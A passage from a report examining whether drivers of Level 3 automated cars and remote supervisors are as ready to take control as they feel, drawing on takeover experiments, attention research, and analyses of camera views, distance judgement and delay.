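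All the drivers took over in time. They took an average of 2.41 seconds without route planning and 2.51 seconds with it, and the slowest took 4.66 seconds. Drivers who had been planning routes were less likely to remember the speed limit that applied during the takeover. Kusch and Frank call this effect weak, but they take it as a sign that the drivers reacted promptly without being fully aware of the situation.

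The near-identical times don't rule out even a large difference in understanding. Participants took over by pressing a button on the steering wheel, which the researchers chose to mark a deliberate decision. Liang and colleagues, however, class pressing such a button as physical readiness, the part of a takeover that hardly varies between situations. The experiment also had far fewer than the planned 120 participants. The researchers had included a second hazard to test driving after the takeover, but they couldn't use it because differences in how people drove had made the situations too unlike each other.

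How close drivers come to a crash is a better indication of danger. In a separate analysis of nine simulator studies with 463 participants, the Dresden team found that doing something else before taking over reduced the smallest time to collision by 1.09 seconds on average. Time to collision is how long it would take to hit something if nobody changed speed or direction. The effect was small to moderate, and the margin of error ranged from almost no effect to a fairly large one.

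Banning other activities would also have a drawback. Drivers with nothing to do became sleepier during the simulated trip, though not critically so, while drivers who planned routes stayed more alert. Kusch and Frank nevertheless rate mentally demanding tasks as possibly unsuitable. They don't rate any kind of task as clearly suitable, because finding no harm in an experiment doesn't show that a task is safe.

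### An early request in a real car

The most encouraging evidence comes from experiments in Sweden. For a dissertation at Chalmers University of Technology, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, Pipkorn (2022) tested drivers in a real Volvo, first on a test track and then on public roads. The drivers believed the car was driving itself, but a second driver, hidden in the back seat, controlled it with another steering wheel and set of pedals.

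In one experiment, 76 people supervised what they thought was a very reliable assistance system for half an hour, as the driver of a Level 2 car would. Then the vehicle in front moved aside and revealed a garbage bag or an inflatable car in their lane. A notable number of them hit it, even though their job was to watch the road. All those who crashed had high trust in the system. Some participants had to keep their hands on the wheel, but this made no difference to when they started steering, so it didn't help them recognise the problem sooner.

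When an automated system instead asked drivers to take over *before* the same obstacle appeared, nobody crashed. Once back in control, they generally handled the hazards about as well as comparison groups who had been driving manually or with adaptive cruise control. Pipkorn concludes that the severe delays and poor driving seen in earlier simulator studies did not appear in these more realistic tests.

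Earlier experiments may have exaggerated how slowly drivers of automated cars respond to a request to take over. In many of them, the request and the obstacle appeared at the same moment. The drivers of the automated car had to put away their other task and grasp the wheel during the emergency, while the comparison drivers were already holding it. Part of the delay was therefore the time needed to get ready. People may also take more risks in a simulator because they know they can't get hurt.

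This is a fair criticism of studies that present such delays as a lasting effect of automation. It is less of a defence of Level 3 driving, because real drivers also need time to get ready and may reach an obstacle before they are. The experiments show that people can cope when a clear request comes early enough, but not that it will always come that early.

The public-road experiment measured where drivers looked, though it included no staged hazard. For up to 15 seconds after the request, drivers spent less time looking at the road ahead than they did in manual driving. That is longer than the ten seconds in the regulation. Some glances away from the road were useful, since drivers checked the instrument display and had to switch off the automation, and looking in the mirrors could even improve their picture of the traffic. But time spent operating the car leaves less of the ten seconds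 for understanding the road.

All the participants worked for Volvo Cars, although none worked on developing automated driving or as a test driver. They took short drives in an unfamiliar experimental car, and people who have made the same uneventful commute for months may react differently. A hidden driver simulated the automation, so its realism depended on that driver's skill.

In both Pipkorn's experiments and the Dresden ones, drivers who got a request in good time managed to take over, and the serious failures happened when people had to notice the problem themselves. A car can issue a request early for an expected motorway exit. It can give much less warning of an obstacle that its sensors can't yet detect, and it may give none if it fails to detect a fault of its own. In that last case, the driver is in the same position as the route planners who got no warning on the test track.

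## Why do people think they have seen more than they have?

The route planners on the Dresden test track who never noticed their car drifting might well have overrated their readiness if asked beforehand, because missing something leaves no gap in memory. A person who fails to notice a third car remembers a road with two cars on it, and learns of the third only if something, such as a horn, draws their attention to it.

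This makes an illusion of readiness possible, but people might know they miss things and allow for it. Psychologists have studied whether they do, mostly outside automated driving.

### Looking without seeing

Inattentional blindness means failing to notice something in plain view because your attention is on something else. In a study by Ulric Neisser, people watched a video of two teams passing a ball and counted the passes while a woman with an umbrella walked across the court. The viewers counted accurately, but the vast majority missed her, according to *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024). Simons and Chabris later replicated the study with a gorilla in place of the woman.

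The viewers could not tell from their accurate counting that they had missed anything. Similarly, somebody answering emails in a Level 3 car cannot tell from how well they answer them whether they have missed something on the road.

People can look at an object without seeing it. Strayer and colleagues had people drive in a simulator, with or without a phone conversation, and then gave them a surprise memory test on the billboards beside the road. The conversation didn't change how likely drivers were to look at a billboard, but it made them worse at recognising the billboards afterwards. White and O'Hare found a similar decline among pilots who talked on the phone during a simulated flight.

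Automation may have the opposite effect with billboards. Jalal Eddine and colleagues gave the same kind of surprise test to 27 people who had driven a simulated motorway twice, once by hand and once with a Level 2 system. Each drive took about ten minutes and passed ten billboards showing company logos. They looked at more billboards during the automated drive and recognised more from that drive in the test.

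The system seems to have freed some of the drivers' attention, which then went to the advertisements. Jalal Eddine and colleagues suspect that this makes people worse at supervising the car, but the experiment didn't test takeovers. If they are right, drivers might also fool themselves by taking a detailed memory of the roadside as evidence that they were watching the road.

### Expecting to notice

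A related failure, change blindness, occurs when people don't notice that part of a scene has changed. In an experiment by Simons and Levin, a stranger swapped places with someone else during a brief interruption to a conversation, and about half of the people talking to the stranger didn't notice. Looking down at a screen is also an interruption for a Level 3 driver, and a car that was well behind may be alongside when the driver looks up again.

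Levin and other colleagues then described changes like these to people and asked whether they would notice them. Most said they would, even for changes that hardly anybody detects. The researchers called this mistake "change blindness blindness". People still made it when they saw the changes on video, in real time, instead of in still pictures.

This is close to a measurement of felt readiness minus actual readiness, and felt readiness was greater. One possible explanation is that the people making the predictions already knew what was going to change. A disappearing scarf is hard to miss once somebody has pointed it out. Drivers may make a similar mistake when they wonder whether they could cope with a stopped car ahead, because they are already paying attention to the car they imagine.

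*Change blindness blindness* (Beck, Levin and Angelone, 2007) suggests a more specific explanation, which is that people don't realise how much it helps to be looking for something. Participants who viewed scenes for another reason missed more changes than those who knew to look for them, especially in complex scenes, yet people who predicted the results expected both groups to do equally well. If drivers make the same mistake, they may judge their readiness by how well they see when watching for hazards, and so overestimate what they would notice while watching a film.

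According to *Exploiting failures in metacognition through magic*, however, people understand intuitively that dividing their attention makes them notice less, but can be oblivious to their failure to notice large, unexpected changes. In some visual tasks they even underestimate their abilities. So a driver might admit that reading makes her less aware of the traffic but misjudge how much less.

People also overestimate what others see. *Justice is (change) blind* reports four experiments on how this might affect negligence cases. Participants overestimated what an observer *should* see and what an observer could be blamed for failing to see. When they considered invented negligence cases based on the blindness experiments, this mistake could count against a defendant who had missed something that ordinary people also miss.

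This matters for the "obvious circumstances" in section 1b. A judge who has just heard that the car drifted over the line for several seconds may find it hard to imagine not noticing. The judge would then have the same illusion as the driver, and would blame the driver because of it.

### How well do drivers judge their own driving?

Predictions about scarves and strangers are only loosely related to driving. In *Awareness of Performance Decrements Due to Distraction in Younger and Older Drivers*, Horrey, Lesch and Garabet (2007) tested drivers' judgements on a closed track. Forty people, 20 aged 18 to 34 and 20 aged 55 to 82, drove a minivan around a half-mile loop. They had to time their approach to five large clocks so that they passed each one while its arrow was in the green half, and to stop as quickly as possible when a traffic light changed.

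Each person did this for three blocks of about 15 minutes. In two of them they also did mental arithmetic over a phone, adding each number they heard to the one before. Driving got worse on every measure, and a hands-free phone didn't solve the problem:

| | Driving only | Hand-held phone | Hands-free phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clocks passed correctly | 82.2% | 71.1% | 73.9% |
| Time to respond by braking | 0.88 seconds | 0.96 seconds | 0.94 seconds |
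| Errors in stopping at the light | 26% | 48% | 48% |

Between blocks, the drivers rated how well they had done at each task. Horrey and colleagues compared each driver's drop in self-rating with their actual drop in performance. If drivers knew how much the phone had affected them, the two drops would be strongly correlated. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship between them, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship.

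The correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.16. Only the −0.38, for stopping errors with the hands-free phone, was clearly different from zero, and it meant that the drivers who thought the phone had affected them least tended to be those it had affected most. That correlation was −0.91 among young men and 0.71 among older men, so the older men judged themselves rather well on that task. But each of these groups had only about ten people, and with 24 subgroup correlations, a few could look striking by chance.

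The weak overall correlation shows that drivers don't know which of them the phone has affected most, but it doesn't show that they overrate themselves on average. Suppose three drivers lose 5, 10 and 15 points and guess that they have lost 30, 20 and 30. Their guesses are uncorrelated with their losses, yet all three overestimate how much they lost. Horrey and colleagues don't report whether drivers underestimated their losses on average, which we would need to know to establish an illusion.

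Phone use may be part of the reason drivers misjudge their own performance. In *Cell-phone use diminishes self-awareness of impaired driving*, Sanbonmatsu and colleagues had an experimenter count errors such as leaving the lane or missing a stop, and drivers then rated how safely they had driven. People who hadn't been on the phone rated themselves lower when they had made more errors. The phone users made more serious errors, but their ratings were unrelated to how many they had made.

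A plausible explanation is that people need attention both to drive well and to notice when they are driving badly, and a phone conversation leaves less of it for both. Phone calls also impair responses to events more than they impair lane keeping, so a distracted driver sees the car staying in its lane and feels they are driving well. Lane keeping is even less informative in a Level 3 car, because the automation steers however little the driver has noticed.

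### Misses without consequences

People in automated vehicles get less of the feedback that could correct some of this overconfidence. A person who overlooks a cyclist while driving by hand may have to brake hard, and will probably be more careful at the next junction. An automated vehicle usually avoids the cyclist whether or not the person inside has seen them, so a person who missed the cyclist doesn't find out.

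In a hypothetical example, a car meets 2,000 hazards and needs its driver's help with two of them. The driver misses half of all the hazards, including, on average, one of the two that need her. She has then missed 1,000 hazards but felt the effect of only one. If the car meets ten hazards a week, she feels the effect of a miss, on average, only once in nearly four years.

Years without a felt miss can also make her beliefs less accurate, even if she reasons well about the evidence. Suppose she believes that she misses only one hazard in ten. If that were true, she would have about an 82% chance of getting through 2,000 hazards without a felt miss. Since she actually misses half, her chance is about 37%. So more than a third of drivers like her would have no felt misses after nearly four years, and each could reasonably take this as modest evidence that they had been paying attention.

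(This assumes that the driver is as likely to miss a hazard the car can't handle as any other. Fog could make both of them worse at once, which would make felt misses a bit more common.)

If the manufacturer makes the car ten times as reliable, the driver feels the effect of a miss once in 20,000 hazards instead of once in 2,000. This improves safety but gives her even fewer chances to learn how much she misses.

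Feedback can help when drivers get it. According to *The Effect of Driver Cognitive Abilities and Distractions in Situation Awareness* (2016), drivers who had met a hazard generally had better situation awareness afterwards. It is less clear how long this effect lasts. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger et al., 2025), a Level 3 simulator study, people's trust fell immediately after the automation failed and then recovered fully. That was trust in the car rather than confidence in their own perception, but a scare may similarly have little lasting effect on how ready someone feels.

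### How can researchers measure felt and actual awareness?

The easiest way to find out how aware people feel is to ask them. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, has people rate how well they understood a situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had available. In its three-part version, the score is

SART = understanding − (demand − supply).

A high score therefore means that a person felt they understood the scene and had attention to spare. But missing a hazard can raise a person's score for situation awareness. A driver who misses a motorcycle coming up fast behind her might think the road is empty. On scales from 1 to 7, she might rate her understanding 6, the demand 2 and her supply of attention 5, which gives a score of 9. Had she noticed the motorcycle, she might have rated her understanding 5, the demand 5 and her supply of attention still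 5, for a score of 5.

SART is still useful for measuring how aware people feel. To detect an illusion, researchers also need a separate measure of what the person took in, because a driver who was right that the road was empty could also give a rating of 9.

The best-known way to get that second measure is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers freeze a simulation without warning, hide the scene, ask questions such as "Is there a vehicle in the left lane?" and check the answers against what was there.

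Researchers often adapt the method. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Drivers' Stationary Gaze Entropy and Situation Awareness*, Ding, Murzello and colleagues (2024) put 48 drivers through eight simulated Level 3 drives and asked two questions after each one. Each answer earned 0, 0.5 or 1, so a driver's awareness of a whole drive had only five possible scores, from 0 to 2. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this is rather coarse. Also, because the questions came after the drive, a driver who saw something and forgot it can get the same score as one who never saw it.

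They hoped that eye movements could eventually replace the questions. Drivers with higher scores spread their gaze more evenly between the road, the mirrors and the dashboard. After a driver had perceived the hazard, a measure of this spread explained 95% of the variation in the scores. But that figure comes from a line fitted to only five points, apparently one for each possible score, so it doesn't mean that a camera could tell how aware an individual driver is.

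Researchers can test for an illusion by asking people how confident they are in each answer, then subtracting the share of correct answers from their average confidence, much as in the invented example of the closed lane.

However, people can show no overconfidence on average and still not know which of their answers are wrong. This is true of someone who is 60% sure of every answer and gets six out of ten right. Someone deciding whether to pull out needs to know whether they have judged that particular gap correctly.

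The questions can also hint at what a driver might have missed. Asking "Was there a cyclist on your right?" suggests that there might have been one, and a driver who had felt comfortable may become unsure. To measure how ready she felt during the trip, researchers would have to ask for an overall estimate, such as how many of the next ten questions she expected to get right, before asking about anything specific.

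### Seeing the bag and waiting for the car

Some drivers see a hazard and still don't act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports the Volvo experiments with the garbage bag and the inflatable car. Of the 76 drivers who had to avoid the object themselves, 21 (28%) hit it while looking straight at it.

Better instructions made little difference. In one experiment, 16 people read a two-page manual on the car's limits and their duty to supervise it, and five of them hit the bag. In the next, 60 people were told explicitly, in classroom training about a week beforehand, that the car wouldn't brake for certain objects. By subtraction, 16 of them (27%) crashed. The display also prompted drivers who looked away too much. These reminders kept their eyes on the road but didn't get them to steer.

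The drivers' explanations were mostly about the car. One who hit the bag told the researchers, "I thought the car would steer away from the bag." In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) report that 95% of the people who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act. In *The automation effect*, Pipkorn (2020) concludes that, without a prompt from the car, some drivers may not understand that they need to respond.

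This is mistaken trust in the car, which is a different error from overrating your own perception. A driver could correctly believe that she has seen the bag, answer a question about it correctly, and still run it over because she wrongly expects the car to steer around it. The two errors also need different remedies, because showing her how much she tends to miss wouldn't help if she had missed nothing.

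The two errors can occur in the same crash, however. The bag briefly came into view well before the vehicle ahead swerved. All five drivers who hit it in the first of those experiments were looking towards it at that point, but four said they hadn't perceived it then. Those four may have looked at the bag without seeing it, then trusted the car after the vehicle ahead swerved.

The trust ratings are also weaker evidence because participants gave them after the event. The five who hit the bag rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.5 for the 11 who avoided it. Some of that difference could be hindsight. Drivers who hit the bag may have found it less embarrassing to say they had trusted the car than to say they froze, and those who had just had to grab the wheel had good reason to trust it less. All the participants were also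 supposed to be supervising a Level 2 system, whereas a Level 3 driver is often right to leave the problem to the car.

An earlier experiment in the same series shows how such trust can go uncorrected. The car braked for the obstacle by itself, and 16 of the 30 drivers, including one who was asleep, neither intervened nor felt any impulse to, most often because they trusted the car. Every car stopped in time, so without the researchers' questions afterwards, the drive would have seemed to justify that trust.

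### Self-ratings after a takeover

Few studies of Level 3 driving compare how well drivers think they performed with how well they actually did. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) mentions discrepancies between the two that Guo and colleagues observed in 2021, but describes them as "not well studied".

Liang and colleagues collected both kinds of data from 57 people in a driving simulator. Each person took over nine times, with 0, 10 or 20 other vehicles per kilometre and a memory task at one of three levels of difficulty. The request to take over came seven seconds before the car would have hit a crash scene ahead, and the driver had to change lanes to get past it. The researchers analysed 466 takeovers after excluding faulty or incomplete trials.

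After each takeover, drivers rated their situation awareness with questions based on SART. They also rated how capable they had been and how demanding the takeover was, and the difference between these two ratings measured their "spare capacity". They then reported whether they were satisfied with their performance, whether they had worried about an accident, and how many seconds they would have liked to add to or subtract from the warning. The simulator recorded how quickly and how well they drove.

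Drivers with higher situation awareness responded faster, especially in their reflexive actions. Spare capacity was more closely related to the quality of the takeover, both as the drivers rated it and as the simulator recorded it. This is some evidence that drivers' sense of how well they are coping is somewhat informative. But the researchers measured both situation awareness and spare capacity partly from eye movements, so these results can't be attributed to the drivers' ratings alone. The researchers were also trying to predict takeover performance, not to check whether individual drivers had overrated themselves.

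The timing of the questions limits what we can learn from the answers about readiness under section 1b. Drivers rated each takeover after it happened, when they knew how it had gone. They had also just done up to eight others, each within about a minute of the automation starting, so they had far more practice and feedback than an ordinary owner would get. A driver deciding whether to start a film has to predict how she would manage a takeover that may not come for months. To test that prediction, researchers would have to interrupt her during the film, ask how much of the traffic she could take in within ten seconds, and then request a takeover.

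## What does a supervisor lose by being outside the vehicle?

At the closed lane, a driver can lean to look past the van in front, hear a lorry before it appears, and remember that the traffic has been crawling for ten minutes. A supervisor in a control room may not be able to do any of this. Dix and colleagues rely mostly on these losses to argue that supervisors are less ready than drivers.

Each loss has its own cause, and a microphone or a better-placed camera might prevent some of the losses. Some of the evidence comes from road vehicles and some from aircraft or robots, and a few claims rest on argument alone.

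### What the cameras leave out

A driver decides from moment to moment where to look. Engineers have largely made that decision for the supervisor in advance, by choosing where the cameras are, which pictures the vehicle sends and how large each one is on the screen.

Dix and colleagues explain the danger using a model from Pradhan and Crundall's work on how young, inexperienced drivers avoid hazards. The model divides the road ahead into four zones. In the *vigilance zone*, which may be several hundred metres away, the driver notices something out of place but can't yet tell what it is, so becomes more alert and makes a mental note to check it again. In the *strategic zone*, the driver looks directly at the clues, weighs them and anticipates what will happen, and may already slow down or change lanes. In the *tactical zone*, the driver fully processes the hazard and chooses a response. In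 the *operational zone*, the nearest, the driver only has time to react.

A driver approaching the roadworks might go through the zones like this:

| Zone | What the driver might see | What the driver can do |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | A flashing light and a cluster of brake lights | Pay more attention |
| Strategic | A lane-closure sign, and cars ahead moving over | Slow down and leave more room |
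| Tactical | The barrier, the solid line and an oncoming car | Decide whether to wait or go |
| Operational | A worker stepping out from behind the barrier | Brake |

By the time the supervisor gets the first picture, the barrier is just in front of the car, but the car is standing still, so the barrier isn't dangerous in itself. The main hazard in letting the car pull out is an oncoming vehicle, which starts in the vigilance zone. In the earlier calculation, the supervisor had to check that about 260 metres of road were clear. Suppose the camera's picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees. At 260 metres, a car 1.8 metres wide takes up about seven pixels. Normal eyesight can separate details about one-sixtieth of a degree apart, enough to divide the same car's width into about 24 parts.

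Dix and colleagues warn that a supervisor who sees selected parts of the scene on separate screens may notice such signs late or not at all. Their warning is based on a model of drivers, and they say that nobody had yet shown how well existing technology could reproduce the way drivers look back and forth between the zones.

There is evidence that missing information causes road accidents. In a study cited by Dix and colleagues, Staubach analysed 474 accidents and found that the risk rises when buildings, other vehicles or bad weather block the view. But those drivers were in their own cars. A van that hides the oncoming lane from the front camera may also hide it from a person in the driver's seat, so only part of the supervisor's restricted view is due to distance.

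An operator who can move a remote camera can also lose track of where it is pointing, whereas a driver can feel that she has turned her head. At a rescue-robot competition in 2002, which Yanco and Drury studied, an operator turned his robot's camera to examine something and forgot to turn it back. He thought he was looking straight ahead when the camera was pointing 90 degrees to the left, and he drove the robot into the crowd.

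Adding cameras doesn't necessarily help either. In *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) tested whether a rear view or sound helped people understand driving videos filmed from the front of a car. Their situation awareness was worse with the rear view, possibly because they had to divide their attention between two pictures. This is a problem for the supervisor at the roadworks, because only the rear camera shows the queue from which an impatient driver might pull out.

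However, cameras can also show things that a driver can't see. Mutzenich studied remotely operated forklifts in warehouses and found that the option to switch between video feeds was a strength of working remotely. A supervisor might be able to look along both sides of the car at once, for example. So whether a remote supervisor sees less than a driver depends on the cameras and on the question the supervisor has to answer.

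### Judging distance and speed

Dix and colleagues write that people's distance estimates differ by up to 29% depending on whether they sit in a car or on a chair beside it, and compare the chair to a supervisor's seat in a control centre. The difference is real, but the people on chairs were more accurate.

The figure comes from *What a car does to your perception* (Moeller, Zoppke and Frings, 2015), in which 45 people on a helipad judged the distance to a traffic cone 4 to 20 metres away. Some sat at the wheel of a Ford Escort. Others sat on a chair, either with a clear view or behind a frame that blocked as much of the view as the car did. Participants gave their estimates by telling an experimenter how far apart to place two other cones to match the distance. They then spent about ten minutes driving, or walking if they had been on a chair, and judged the distances again.

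Everyone underestimated the distances, but drivers did so the most. These are the average estimates after the drive or walk:

| True distance | From the car | From a chair, clear view | From a chair, behind the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 2.33 m | 3.49 m | 3.39 m |
| 12 m | 6.76 m | 8.36 m | 9.01 m |
| 20 m | 10.92 m | 13.77 m | 14.54 m |

Moeller and colleagues don't give the 29% figure themselves. It seems to be the largest difference in their results, 1.16 metres between the car and the unobstructed chair at a true distance of 4 metres.

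The frame made no clear difference, so the blocked view doesn't explain the drivers' error. Moeller and colleagues suggest that distances look shorter to people who can cover them easily, or that drivers treat the car as part of their body and judge distance from its front end. The gap is roughly the length of a bonnet at 4 metres but grows to about 3 metres at 20 metres, so judging from the front end can't explain all of it.

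The drivers' error may even be useful. Moeller and colleagues expect that seeing objects as closer than they are will usually make drivers more cautious. A supervisor without this bias would judge distances better, but might also accept smaller gaps. We can't tell from this experiment whether that happens in a control room, because all the participants were at the scene and looked directly at the cones. Nobody used a screen, judged a speed, or estimated a distance anywhere near the 260 metres at the roadworks.

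Screens may also make it harder to judge distance. According to *Perceiving distance in virtual reality*, relatively few visual cues tell people the absolute distance to something more than about 3 metres away. Absolute distance is measured on an outside scale, such as metres or the viewer's own eye height, whereas relative distance is only whether one car is farther away than another. On a screen, the view comes from the camera's height instead of the viewer's. When drivers watch an approaching vehicle on a monitor, a high camera makes it look farther away and they accept smaller gaps, while a low camera does the opposite. This evidence comes from cameras that replace rear-view mirrors in road vehicles, but it suggests that a camera's position could affect how willing a supervisor is to release the car.

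Speed is hard to judge even from the driver's seat. Dix and colleagues cite a 1980 article by Meyer-Gramcko, in which drivers' estimates of oncoming vehicles' speeds ranged from 50% too low to 13% too high. At the roadworks, someone who thinks an oncoming car is doing 25 km/h when it is doing 50 will expect it to cover only half the distance it actually will while the family's car gets past, and will accept 160 metres of clear road when 260 are needed.

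Dix and colleagues argue that supervisors will find motion harder to judge because they have only camera pictures and abstract readings, such as a numerical speed. This is plausible, but they cite no test comparing how well people judge the same traffic from a car and from a control room. Numerical readings could also help, because a supervisor doesn't need to guess an oncoming car's speed if the vehicle's radar has measured it and the screen displays it.

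### Having no body in the scene

Drivers often feel as if they are part of the car, and some duck under low bridges. They feel the seat press against them as they accelerate and the wheel pull in a rut. Researchers call the absence of these feelings in remote work a "lack of embodiment". Dix and colleagues take the term from a United Nations position paper on remote support and compare the supervisor's situation to a computer game, in which players can't feel what their actions mean.

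The idea combines a claim about missing information with a claim about caring less, and the evidence for the first is better.

Aviation research supports the information claim. In *Latency Requirements for Head-Worn Display S/EVS Applications*, a 2004 NASA review, Bailey, Arthur and Williams explain that people sense motion mainly through the balance organs in the inner ear and the edges of their vision. The centre of the visual field is good for judging a state, such as whether the wings are level, but relatively poor at sensing how fast something is moving. Someone looking at a small screen uses mostly the centre, so they may know where the vehicle is but have a weak sense of its speed.

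This would matter a lot to a remote driver steering through the roadworks, but less to a supervisor whose vehicle is standing still, because there is no acceleration to feel.

Sound may matter more for a stationary vehicle. A horn, a siren or a shouting worker can alert a driver to something outside her field of view. Dix and colleagues compare a supervisor without sound to a driver who plays music too loudly and misses something important. They cite a review of how noise and music affect human performance in general, so this is an argument by analogy. A microphone on the vehicle might solve much of the problem.

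The second claim is that supervisors may feel less responsible because they don't face the physical consequences of a crash. If the car pulls out in front of a lorry, the family inside may be hurt, but the supervisor will not be. A supervisor who feels that less is at stake might check the oncoming lane less carefully and so take in less of what the screen shows.

Dix and colleagues say only that a lack of embodiment can go along with a weaker sense of responsibility, and they don't report measuring it. There are reasons for doubt. Personal danger isn't the only thing that makes people careful, and a supervisor who can talk to the passengers knows that they are real. A mistake also has legal consequences. The bill that Dix and colleagues discuss required liability insurance for the supervisor, covering up to ten million euros for injuries, twice the limit for conventional vehicles. They take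 this as a sign that lawmakers already expected supervisors to make errors. A frightened driver with other drivers hooting behind her may also make a worse decision than a calm person in an office.

### How much does delay matter?

A supervisor outside the vehicle always sees the road after a delay, because each step in delivering the video takes time. The camera captures a frame, a computer in the vehicle compresses it, and a mobile network carries it to the control centre, where another computer decompresses it and displays it at the next screen refresh. If the supervisor responds with a command, there is a further delay while it travels back over the network and the vehicle's software operates the steering or brakes.

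A faster network shortens only some of these steps. Bailey and colleagues show how much delay the equipment itself can add. If a system updates 15 times a second, each update takes 67 milliseconds. A new event waits half an update on average before the system samples it, then a full update to be processed and displayed, which adds up to 100 milliseconds before any network delay. By the same reasoning, a system that updates 30 times a second adds 50 milliseconds. The advertised delay of 5G mobile networks is under 10 milliseconds.

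During each second of delay, a car travels 8.3 metres at 30 km/h and 13.9 metres at 50 km/h.

| Total delay | Distance at 30 km/h | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 0.8 m | 1.4 m |
| 240 milliseconds | 2.0 m | 3.3 m |
| 500 milliseconds | 4.2 m | 6.9 m |

These distances add to the distance the car covers while the person reacts, which is usually much longer. Dix and colleagues calculate that a driver who needs three seconds to react after taking over covers 25 metres at 30 km/h before braking. A 500-millisecond delay would add about four metres, which could still decide whether the car hits a pedestrian.

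Delay does more harm to steering, because steering depends on constant small corrections. Imagine a car that is weaving slightly, from left to right and back every two seconds. With a delay of 500 milliseconds, each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. The remote driver sees the car at its leftmost point and steers right, but by the time the wheels respond, the car is back in the middle and already heading right. The correction pushes it further that way and makes the weaving worse. Engineers describe this lateness as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full cycle:

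phase lag = 360° × delay ÷ length of the cycle.

In a two-second steering cycle, a delay of 100 milliseconds causes a phase lag of 18 degrees, 240 milliseconds causes 43 degrees, and 500 milliseconds causes 90 degrees. Quick corrections have shorter cycles, so the same delay causes a larger lag. A remote driver can compensate by steering more gently and driving more slowly, but that is harder in a narrow gap between a barrier and a queue.

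Dix and colleagues take their limits for delay from aviation. They write that 100 milliseconds is the acceptable maximum when a pilot has to control an aircraft precisely and quickly, and that control is no longer assured above 240 milliseconds. Both numbers are in the review by Bailey and colleagues, who attribute the first to a United States Air Force specification. That limit is the longest delay at which an aircraft's handling counts as satisfactory without improvement. Bailey and colleagues make a slightly weaker claim about the second number, writing that controllability "comes into question" above 240 milliseconds.

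These limits apply to precise, urgent tasks. Bailey and colleagues add that pilots may tolerate more than 350 milliseconds when a task demands less, because they can relax their control. The limits also cover only the delay between the movement of the stick and the response of the aircraft. A pilot on board can see out of the window and feel the aircraft move without delay, whereas a remote driver's view is also delayed.

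In flight simulators with a long delay, pilots performed worse when the simulator moved than when it stood still. Late motion seems to be more disruptive than no motion. A remote driver in an ordinary office chair doesn't feel the vehicle move, so late motion can't mislead them. This makes it less clear that remote drivers need stricter limits on delay than pilots do.

The acceptable delay also depends on the display. In a later NASA paper, Bailey, Arthur and colleagues set the strictest limit, as low as 20 milliseconds, for a wide head-worn display that a pilot relies on to see where to fly. A head-up display that only adds background information to other guidance can be slower. The virtual-reality headset in Dix and colleagues' story is closer to the stricter case.

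Dix and colleagues also cite a 2019 paper on remote driving by Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that delays can severely impair both people's steering and their sense of control. This is more relevant to road vehicles than any aircraft specification, though Dix and colleagues don't take a numerical limit from it. Any limit would have to depend on speed and the room available, since a two-metre error is more dangerous beside a cycle lane than in an empty car park.

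Delay is a serious problem for remote driving, but it matters little when a supervisor only approves a manoeuvre for a stationary vehicle. Bogdoll and colleagues similarly point out that remote assistance has no real-time requirement. If the picture at the roadworks is 500 milliseconds old, an oncoming car at 50 km/h is about seven metres closer than it looks. The supervisor needs 260 metres of clear road, so that error is small compared with the 100-metre error that a misjudged speed could cause. The vehicle also steers itself, so the delay can't make it weave.

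A frozen video picture is dangerous because an empty road looks the same whether the picture is live or frozen. A remote supervisor who waits to be sure that nothing is coming might only be looking at the same frame for longer, and in ten seconds an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 139 metres.

### Missing the journey

A supervisor called to a problem has also missed the approach to it, and first sees the roadworks when the car is already at the barrier. At 50 km/h, a driver who watches the last 300 metres has nearly 22 seconds to notice the sign, the brake lights and the cars moving over. That is about as long as Lu's participants needed to judge which cars on a motorway were faster or slower than their own.

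In an example from Dix and colleagues, heavy rain may cause a vehicle's distance sensors to report obstacles that don't exist, and a supervisor might have to make the sensors less sensitive. But frequent braking could also mean that the car is in a real traffic jam. Somebody who has been in the car for the past ten minutes would probably know which it was. A supervisor who opens the camera views during a gap in the traffic could easily mistake the jam for a sensor error and lower the sensitivity, which would make the car worse at detecting real obstacles.

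This loss is a matter of time and not of distance. A person can watch a vehicle continuously from hundreds of kilometres away, and a person inside it can miss the whole journey:

| | Has watched the journey | Has not watched it |
|---|---|---|
| In the vehicle | A safety driver | A Level 3 driver absorbed in a film |
| Outside the vehicle | A remote supervisor who watches one vehicle continuously | A technical supervisor who has just received an alert |

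To measure the effect of distance, researchers would have to compare someone inside the vehicle with someone outside it who had been doing the same thing beforehand. A safety driver and a technical supervisor who has just received an alert differ in both respects, so comparing them would probably overstate the harm of distance.

Dix and colleagues compare a Level 3 driver with a technical supervisor, which is closer to a fair test if the driver has been looking away. Even then, the driver knows something about the trip, for example that she is on the way to the airport, that it has been raining since she set off, and that the car has been stopping and starting. She may have looked up now and then. Nobody can say how much this helps without testing it, because a vague memory of the trip could also mislead her about current road conditions.

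The law does not require supervisors to have this history, because the vehicle must be able to operate without permanent supervision. An operating company could pay somebody to watch each vehicle constantly, but it would need as many supervisors as vehicles and would save little by removing the driver.

Supervisors can, however, gain recent experience of a stretch of road that a driver lacks. In Dix and colleagues' story, the employee with the headset recognises the roadworks at once because he has already steered several vehicles through them that morning. He knows where the solid line runs and where the lane narrows. A parent driving the same family to the airport might be seeing the roadworks for the first time.

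## How fast and how accurately do remote supervisors understand a scene?

Dix and colleagues cite one measurement in which remote operators needed between 29 and more than 162 seconds to become aware of the situation, depending on the problem. In Lu's motorway clips, people needed about 20 seconds or more to judge which cars were faster or slower, so the remote operators look slower, and several times slower on some problems.

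But Lu's participants were watching a screen too. Neither study tested anyone inside the vehicle, so the difference between their results can't show the effect of distance. The longer times still deserve attention because they come from people helping a real vehicle that had got stuck.

### Half a minute or nearly three

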